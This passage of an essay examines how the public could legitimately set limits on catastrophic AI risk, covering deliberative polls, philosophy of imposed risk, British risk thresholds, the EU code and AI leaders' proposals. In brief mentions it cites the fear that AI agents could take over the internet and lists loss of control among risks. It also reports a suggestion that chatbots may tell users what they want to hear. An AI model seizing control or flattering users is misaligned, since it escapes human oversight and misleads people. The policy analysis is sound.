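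Fishkin and four colleagues also ran a deliberative poll on governments using AI to resettle refugees, place unemployed people in work programmes and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive of AI after learning about these uses, according to Stanford CDDRL, so studying a technology does not always make people more cautious. The Canadians may have grown more opposed because they learned about a danger with no known upper limit, while much of what people learned about parole software was how it would work and who would check it.

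No citizens' jury, citizens' assembly or deliberative poll on catastrophic risk from AI appears to have reported results in 2025 or 2026. Holding one would be a natural next step, since the Canadian forums show that ordinary people are willing to spend a weekend considering a similar choice.

### An audience that chose to come

The closest thing to a before-and-after study of views on catastrophic AI risk is a survey of people at a book event. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares at Harvard University. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed his argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections, and then took questions.

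Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent.

That jump exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60 percent range to the next one up. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, which is too few to show a trend.

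Before the talk, the audience was far more worried than most people. Ninety-three percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. AI researchers who answered a similar question about the probability in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent, but they were not told to assume unimpeded development.

The event lacked most of what makes a deliberative poll informative. Attendees chose to come, the only talk argued for one side, and no control group answered the questions twice without attending. Forty people who completed the first survey did not complete the second, and if sceptics were more likely to leave early, the remaining answers would overstate the shift. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, including the possibility that people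 felt pressure to agree with the talk.

Even a perfect version of this survey would have measured how likely people think a catastrophe is, not how much risk they would accept for a cure. In Bostrom's simplest model, for example, someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 70 percent should still want to go ahead with the technology.

### Who writes the briefing

Critics of deliberative forums often argue that the organisers can steer participants by choosing what they read and whom they meet. Hewitt and colleagues think highly of the method but concede that experts cannot compile a briefing from a neutral position. The Canadian figures partly support the critics, because most of the change came on the day the experts spoke.

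The usual remedy is to have people from opposing sides check the briefing material. This works best when the sides are well known and roughly agree on what is in dispute. On catastrophic AI risk, the sides disagree even about whether the briefing should spend a page on the danger. A control group does not solve the problem either, because it can show that the event changed people's minds but not whether a different briefing would have changed them in the other direction.

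Organisers could test whether it matters who writes the briefing by randomly assigning each half of the participants a briefing from a different team. Suppose that, at the end of the weekend, people who read a briefing by supporters of faster AI would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk, and people who read one by supporters of a pause would accept 1 in 12,000. The choice of author would then hardly matter. If the second figure were 1 in a million, nobody should quote either figure as the public's considered view.

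### Whether groups polarise

When people with similar views discuss a subject, their views often become more extreme. Deliberative polls try to prevent this by mixing people at random, using moderators and keeping the final answers private. The evidence that this works is fairly good. Across four American deliberative polls on subjects such as taxes, climate policy and chatbots, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, according to Hewitt and colleagues.

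The Canadian panels were at greater risk of polarisation because organisers recorded each person's position in front of the others. Vancouver looks like a case of it, since the panel leaned against proceeding by ten to six after the experts had spoken and by 14 to two a day later. But in Halifax the majority against proceeding shrank, from 11 to seven to ten to eight. Public pressure does not seem to have distorted the overall result much. In a questionnaire that 73 panellists filled in afterwards, 42 percent said yes and 55 percent said no, close to the 46 and 53 percent recorded in front of the group.

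### Small samples and chosen questions

If five of the 57 Canadian opponents had changed sides, the forums would have produced a majority for going ahead. Even a random sample of 106 people could differ from the whole population by nearly ten percentage points in either direction. For the 52 people from Colorado, the margin is about 14 points. Deliberative polls can measure changes in opinion more precisely because the same people answer twice, but estimating a risk cutoff precisely still requires a large sample.

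A larger sample would not help if the participants did not represent the public. Among the Canadian panellists who filled in the questionnaire, 8 percent had no education beyond high school and 18 percent had a family income below $40,000, compared with 36 and 37 percent in the telephone survey. Organisers can pay people more, cover child care and reserve places for groups that seldom reply. They can also compare participants' first answers with those of people who declined, to see whether the volunteers held unusual views from the start.

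Sponsors can also avoid unwelcome answers by leaving out the question. Meta asked people how chatbots like its own should behave, but not whether companies should build much more powerful systems. Chatbot behavior was a legitimate subject for a company designing chatbots, but the result does not show public consent to AI development in general. The Canadian government, by contrast, paid for a forum that could tell it not to proceed at all, and the forum did so. Sponsors also have influence after a consultation ends. *Engineering organs, hopes and hybridity* notes that lawmakers in Switzerland and the Netherlands did not take account of the results of consultations that the authorities themselves had started. Whether a forum's conclusions should bind a government is a separate question about legitimacy.

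### Talking to an AI model instead

Deliberative polls are slow and expensive, and millions of people already discuss politics with chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a conversation with an AI model changes opinions in the same direction as deliberation does. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and gave each person one of 12 topics, which covered 65 policy proposals and came from the four earlier deliberative polls, including Meta's. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with one of six AI models, and the rest talked to a model about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after their conversations.

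The conversations averaged about ten minutes, and about 44 percent of those who discussed their topic said their views had changed. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. Talking about travel had no such effect, so simply using a chatbot does not explain the result. The six models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, influenced people in much the same way.

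The gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same after the chatbot conversations, although it had shrunk in the deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this. Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, who have to listen to strangers who disagree with them, people talking to a chatbot can steer the conversation.

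The match in direction is also weaker evidence than it appears. It is an average over many proposals, so a model could still push people in the wrong direction on any one of them. The deliberative polls took place between 2019 and 2023, and the models may have learned about their results in training. For a new subject, such as the risk worth taking for a cure, there would be no earlier result to learn from or check against.

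A chatbot would be a poor choice for guiding people on that subject in any case, because the company that built it might gain or lose a great deal from the answer. Hewitt and colleagues single out shifts that benefit a model's maker as especially worrying. An organiser could still use several companies' models to rehearse a deliberative poll cheaply before inviting a random sample to meet, for instance to find out which parts of a briefing people might misunderstand.

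## When a risk imposed on everyone is legitimate

Suppose a citizens' assembly of a hundred people studied AI for several weekends and settled on 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe. The government would know what a well-informed group thought, but someone who preferred a limit of 1 in a million could still ask why the assembly's figure should bind them. The answer depends on what makes a decision legitimate.

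### Say, procedure and result

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy, the say people have in a decision and how well the decision solves their problems. In a 2013 article on the European Union, Vivien Schmidt added a third, the fairness and openness of the procedure that connects people's say to the outcome. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes the three as a chain and argues that citizens should be able to trace what they said through to the outcome.

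Cambridge's decision on recombinant DNA did well on all three counts. Elected councillors voted on it after a lay board had heard both sides at length, and the rules protected residents without stopping the research. But a decision can be strong in one respect and weak in another. If a company secretly built a safe AI that cured lung scarring, the result would be excellent, but nobody outside the company would have had a say. Voters in a referendum all have a say, but the procedure is poor if one side can afford ten times as much advertising as the other.

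Nobody can observe the result of a catastrophic risk until it is too late to decide differently. If a company took a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and no one died, that would not show that it had been entitled to take the risk. People must judge beforehand whether the risk is reasonable on the evidence, so its legitimacy depends heavily on who examines the evidence and who can object.

### Exposing people who have not agreed

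Philosophers have found it hard to say when one person may expose another to risk without consent. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick started from the view that people have rights nobody may violate, and asked how small a chance of violating a right counts as a violation. If any chance counted, nobody would be allowed to drive a car, but if only actual harm counted, people could play Russian roulette on strangers as long as the gun did not go off. Nozick considered allowing risky acts if the person taking the risk compensates the victims. That condition could not be met after a catastrophe that killed 100 million people, because no company could pay for that many deaths and the dead cannot be compensated.

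Nozick also thought that people who ban a risky activity for their own safety owe something to those the ban disadvantages, such as an epileptic who is not allowed to drive. By the same reasoning, a society that slowed AI down to protect itself might owe something to patients like the retired teacher, perhaps more money for research with no risk of catastrophe.

Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argues that people have a right not to be exposed to danger by others, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gains from being able to drive. The farmer who shares the risk of an engineered pandemic but cannot get the drug gains nothing, so on Hansson's test the risk is unacceptable, however small. Supplying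 the drug cheaply in the farmer's country might make the same risk acceptable.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon asked whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. He compared people's complaints one at a time, so many small complaints could not add up to outweigh a large one. Johann Frick applied this approach to risk in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) by looking at each person's prospects before anyone knows who the victims will be.

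Comparing complaints this way gives an odd result for the break-even programme, which saves 10,000 lives a year and has a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 million people. Each person's own risk of death is about 1 in 800,000 a year. Someone with 40 years left therefore loses an expected 26 minutes of life for each year the programme runs, while the teacher stands to lose years if the government refuses it. The teacher has the larger complaint, so the programme should go ahead. By the same reasoning, it should go ahead even if the yearly chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, when each person would lose a little over four hours and the expected deaths would be ten times the lives saved. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to add together the small losses to billions of people.

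### The argument against the present arrangement

Critics of the AI companies often argue along these lines:

1. People have a claim to a say in any decision that exposes them to a grave risk.
2. The development of advanced AI exposes everyone to such a risk.
3. A few companies and governments now decide how much of that risk to take.
4. The present arrangement therefore lacks legitimacy.

The claim to a say resembles what the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *After the Revolution?* (1970), called the principle of affected interests. People can have a say without having a veto, as citizens do over how high their taxes are, even though most of them are outvoted at some point. Giving everyone a veto would forbid nearly everything, because among 8 billion people someone will object to any risk. It would also forbid caution, since the teacher has not agreed to a delay either.

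The teacher's position is a harder problem, because a government that holds back a treatment leaves patients facing a near-certain death, which is as grave as anything the farmer faces. This is a good reason to include patients among the people with a claim, and it counts against any consultation that covers only the danger. It does little to justify the companies' decisions, because patients have no more say in them than anyone else does.

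A sceptic could also doubt that the public has a view worth consulting. American support for caution ranges from about a third to more than four fifths, depending on the poll and its wording. Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on public engagement with scientists*, surveyed 7,066 American adults. Forty-nine percent said public opinion should play an important role in policy on scientific issues, and 51 percent said it should not because the issues are too complex for the average person to understand.

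The same people were not ready to leave every decision to experts. Only 34 percent agreed that scientists know best what is good for the public, and 51 percent wanted science events to give the public a say about stopping research that crosses moral boundaries. Unstable answers are a good reason not to govern by poll but a weaker reason to ignore the public, because people can hold a steady view about who should decide, and under what rules, without having one about whether the right cutoff is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

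One objection to the claim that AI exposes everyone to a grave risk is that the danger is speculative. If alleging a catastrophe were enough, anyone could demand a vote on anything. Before the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, a few people went to court because they feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years, and no referendum was necessary. Nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI, and the people who build it say the danger is serious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive listed loss of control and bioterrorism among the risks, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet (Amodei, 2026). He may be mistaken, but his company can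 hardly tell the public that the risk is too fanciful to discuss when he describes it this way.

If the risk falls on everyone, a national vote will not satisfy the principle. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, and people not yet born cannot vote anywhere. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin concluded from this reasoning that nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. Short of that, governments can make treaties, or organisers can draw participants by lottery from many countries, as they did for a 100-member Global Assembly on climate change in 2021. An American law on AI would still be easier to justify to the farmer than an American company's decision because lawmakers have to give public reasons, but the farmer could not vote out either the lawmakers or the company.

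Voters can replace the officials who, in most countries, have chosen to let companies build stronger models, so defenders of the present arrangement can argue that elected governments already speak for the public. However, an election settles hundreds of issues at once, and few candidates tell voters how much catastrophic risk they would accept. Laws can also come too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI can be transformed in the several years Congress may take to act, though he grants that governments often have good reason to be slow. A law that takes years to pass can still be legitimate, but companies keep deciding how much risk to take until it passes.

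The premises hold up fairly well, but the conclusion is too simple, because legitimacy comes in degrees and does not depend only on having a say. The present arrangement gives the public very little say and has no settled procedure for weighing objections. It might still produce a good result, but nobody can know yet. A government that took over the decision and made it in secret would do no better.

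### Britain's limits on industrial risk

Publishing a numerical limit on risk can constrain what companies and officials may do. In 1987 Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell in England, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The regulator did so a year later in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, and in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) it applied the approach to hazardous industry in general.

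The guidance divides risks into three bands. If an activity gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, the regulator will normally refuse it whatever its benefits. Below 1 in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable". In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The regulator calls these risks "tolerable", meaning that people put up with them for the benefits and trust that someone is keeping them under control.

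Officials based these limits partly on risks that people already ran. The limit for workers, 1 in 1,000 a year, was roughly the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs. This approach shares a weakness with Starr's method, because miners may put up with a danger they have never found acceptable.

Limits on individual risk also lead to strange results for global disasters. A disaster that kills 100 million people kills about 1 person in 80, so its yearly chance can be 80 times higher than the limit on each person's own risk. The 2001 guidance has a separate limit for large accidents, under which the chance of a single accident killing 50 or more people should be below 1 in 5,000 a year. The last row of the table extends this limit to 100 million deaths by reducing the permitted chance in proportion to the number of deaths.

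| Rule | Highest permitted yearly chance of a disaster that kills 100 million |
|---|---|
| Each person's risk must be tolerable (1 in 10,000) | 1 in 125 |
| Each person's risk must be broadly acceptable (1 in a million) | 1 in 12,500 |
| Large-accident limit, extended in proportion to deaths | 1 in 10 billion |

The limit in the top row would permit an expected 800,000 deaths a year, because a limit on each person's risk does not depend on how many people die together. The limit in the bottom row would amount to a ban, because it is so strict that no developer could show it had been met. The regulator meant its guidance for power stations and chemical plants, not for this use. But the example shows that before adopting an established limit, an AI regulator would have to decide whether 100 million deaths in one disaster are worse than 100 million separate ones. Economic models and many people's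 intuitions disagree on that question.

The other difficulty is that nobody knows the probability. Engineers can use the failure rates of valves and pumps to estimate how often a chemical plant will leak. But when two groups of scientists estimated the risk from laboratory accidents, their results differed by a factor of millions, and the accident data for AI are worse than those for laboratories. A regulator could instead limit something it can measure, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a virus, or how often the model's safeguards fail under attack. Experts would then have to decide what limit on capabilities would keep the risk within the public's limit, and most of their disagreement about the probability would remain.

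### Boards, assemblies, laws and votes

The public can also take part more directly, and each way of doing so requires someone to measure something different.

| Way of giving the public a say | What it would have to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published risk threshold | The chance and size of a disaster | Nobody can yet estimate the chance |
| Lay review board | Whether a project's safeguards match its hazards | Whoever appoints the members has influence |
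| Citizens' assembly | The highest risk that members accept after study | The rest of the public has not studied the subject |
| Legislation | Whether companies keep to limits that inspectors can check | Lawmakers are slow and answer only to their own voters |
| Referendum | Support for one proposal among people who understand it | A yes or no vote cannot reveal a risk cutoff |

A lay board would be useful only if it could inspect companies' unreleased systems, as Cambridge's board could inspect plans for Harvard's unfinished laboratories. It could then check whether the safeguards existed and worked. It would be poorly suited to deciding how much risk the world should bear, because nine residents of San Francisco have no more right than nine engineers to consent on the farmer's behalf.

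An assembly could consider that question. The organisers would have to specify the cures, their likely date and the safer alternatives, then ask each member privately for the highest risk they would accept. They should publish all the answers, because the median could be 1 in 10,000 whether nearly everyone was close to that figure or a third of the members would accept no risk at all. They should also reserve some places for seriously ill people.

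According to Weinberg, small panels can deliberate carefully but reach few people, while referendums and online consultations reach many people in less depth. AI could help organisers summarise the views of tens of thousands of participants, but it could also lose rare views, which in a consultation on AI might be those of patients. In one of Weinberg's examples, 200 out of 10,000 comments on a transit plan raise a concern about one immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary folds them into a vague category or drops them.

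Voters have settled a few disputes about technological risk. In November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and 50.5 percent said no, so the plant never opened. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if the plant was rejected, so some people were probably voting on him. In 1998 two thirds of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to ban genetically modified animals, after scientists had warned that the ban would cripple medical research. In 2005 a majority approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops. The Swiss drew much the same line between medicines and food that surveys found across Europe, and their votes had legal force. But neither Swiss vote shows how much risk the voters would have accepted.

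Countries can combine these methods. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly of 99 members studied abortion over several weekends before parliament put the question to a referendum in 2018. An assembly on AI could recommend a cutoff, lawmakers could turn it into rules that inspectors can check compliance with, and voters could accept or reject those rules. That would take years, so the process suits abortion law better than AI, which may change before the vote.

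### A demand for public buy-in

On October 22, 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence in a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the signatories included Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures.

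The condition of scientific consensus concerns the result, while public buy-in gives people a say, so even a demonstrably safe superintelligence would have to wait for the public's agreement. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers complain that companies are going ahead without "broad public consent".

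The statement is about 30 words long and barely defines buy-in. Buy-in could mean 51 percent of Americans in a poll, or a large majority in every country after a year of debate. The signatories did not specify who would certify that the public had agreed, or whether the public could later change its mind. This vagueness probably made it easier for both Bannon and Prince Harry to sign, but a government adopting the ban would have to settle all of these points.

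The Future of Life Institute's own polling complicates the demand for buy-in. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that about two thirds of Americans opposed building superhuman AI before it is proven safe, or at all. But when asked who should determine the path of advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organisations first and national government agencies a close second. Many of these people might accept a limit set by experts who did not work for the AI companies. For them, buy-in might mean trusting the procedure rather than voting on the risk.

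A ban would also delay any cures that depend on superintelligence. The institute answers that AI tools could help solve humanity's most pressing problems without it. Such tools may be enough for drugs like rentosertib, which came from specialised systems. It is unknown whether they could also do something as ambitious as halting ageing, and the strength of the case for a ban depends partly on whether they could.

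### Who sets the limits now

In the European Union, AI companies set their own risk limits and officials review them. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission with input from more than 1,000 participants, explains how a company can comply. A company that signs its safety chapter must examine four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company defines levels of risk, based mainly on what a model can do. It then decides which levels are acceptable and justifies its decision to the Commission's AI Office.

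Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta refused. The code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. A British nuclear operator must show that it meets the regulator's number, whereas an AI company in Europe proposes its own standard and reports whether it has met it. A reasonable defence of this arrangement is that a number would be meaningless until someone can measure the risk. Officials can also learn by comparing the companies' reasons, and under the Act they may fine companies from August 2026. But the public has no part in deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

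On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

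They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a guess among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not go below an agreed score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

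Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures four days later and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that the score covers only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in how much they would help someone build a virus. Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game the score, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

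Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure risk, and no perplexity score corresponds to a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if a company broke it. They wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but did not explain how it would do so. They had taken a similar position in 2023, when they and Ilya Sutskever wrote that people should determine the limits of such systems democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. OpenAI did pay ten teams that year to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, but the rules were mostly about how chatbots should behave.

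Amodei has gone further towards involving governments. The September essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate limits with government support, and that governments seek agreement with China. It also argued that "society must have a say", and that a slower pace would leave time for public debate. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators, and limits on AI systems that improve themselves. If Congress passed such a law, elected officials would have a real part in the decision. For now, the company would decide for itself whether to stop: Amodei writes that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

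In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks the industry should not shape its own regulation at all. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that evaluators on ordinary salaries, working beside colleagues who earn several times as much, would soon apply for jobs at the company or be outmatched. Karpf also suspects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic.

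A proposal can benefit Anthropic and still be good, and Amodei does want governments to make the evaluators compulsory. Karpf's point about enforcement is harder to answer, because a voluntary limit lasts only as long as the companies want it to. But enforcement alone would not give the public a say. Evaluators with the powers of a bank supervisor could confirm that a company had kept to its limit, while someone else would have to decide whether the limit was right.

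### The votes on data centres

Americans voted on one part of the AI industry, its data centres, in November 2026. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in ten states, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists electricity bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' reasons.

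These votes are weak evidence of what people think about catastrophic risk. A resident who worries about an engineered virus is no safer if a company builds the same data centre 50 miles away. The votes also reverse the usual pattern, because the harms were concrete and local, while the benefits of AI were diffuse and mostly for people elsewhere. They do show that people will use a vote when the law gives them one. Local planning rules let these towns vote on the buildings, but no comparable law lets anyone vote on what companies train inside them.

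### Cures as a political argument

Opponents of AI regulation often invoke the sick. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it been built, "a form of murder". Altman made a gentler version of the argument in a 2025 essay about curing cancer with ten gigawatts of computing power. He wrote that with too little computing power, society might have to choose between curing cancer and tutoring every student, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". Altman was arguing for more data centres and did not mention regulation, but the same argument could be made against any rule that limited them.

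Some AI leaders cite the promise of cures and still want to limit or slow AI development. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman mention treatments for diseases just before calling it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, but they go on to propose limits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He uses these hopes to argue against stopping AI development, but he still wants to slow it down.

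The argument is serious because the deaths would be real and hardly anyone would notice them. If AI would eventually prevent half of the world's 62 million deaths a year, each year of delay would lead to 31 million deaths, more than any war has caused in a single year. A legislator who ignored that figure would be as careless as one who ignored the risk of a pandemic.

But thirty-one million people are about 0.4 percent of the world's population, so a year's delay would, on average, prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of work on safety could "greatly reduce the risk". Someone who expects the same cures but thinks the delay would make AI no safer should oppose it. They disagree about how much safety research can achieve. Calling supporters of delay murderers does not help to resolve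 that, and the same reasoning would make murderers of people who caused deaths by moving too fast.

The argument also works only against rules that would delay a cure. A requirement to test general-purpose models for dangerous biological capabilities would not stop Insilico's trial of rentosertib, but a ban on all large training runs might well delay treatments that nobody has yet discovered. People who invoke patients against "regulation" in general don't check whether a particular rule would delay a cure, and neither do people who assume that no rule could lead to a death.

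Andreessen invests in AI companies and Altman runs one, so both have an interest in faster AI development. That is a reason to check their estimates, but not to dismiss the patients they mention. Patients can also speak for themselves, and they do not all want the same thing. The teacher might want the drug as soon as possible, or might put the grandchildren's safety first.

AIDS patients in the United States won a say in a similar decision. In October 1988 about a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. *Impure Science* (1996), by the sociologist Steven Epstein, describes how activists learned the science, argued with researchers and won seats on the committees that planned government-funded trials. The FDA kept its power to refuse a drug but created quicker routes to approval. In 1994 a company wanted to use one of those routes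 for a new AIDS drug. Some of the activists asked the FDA to insist on a larger trial first, because they had come to believe that patients also suffer when nobody finds out whether a drug works.
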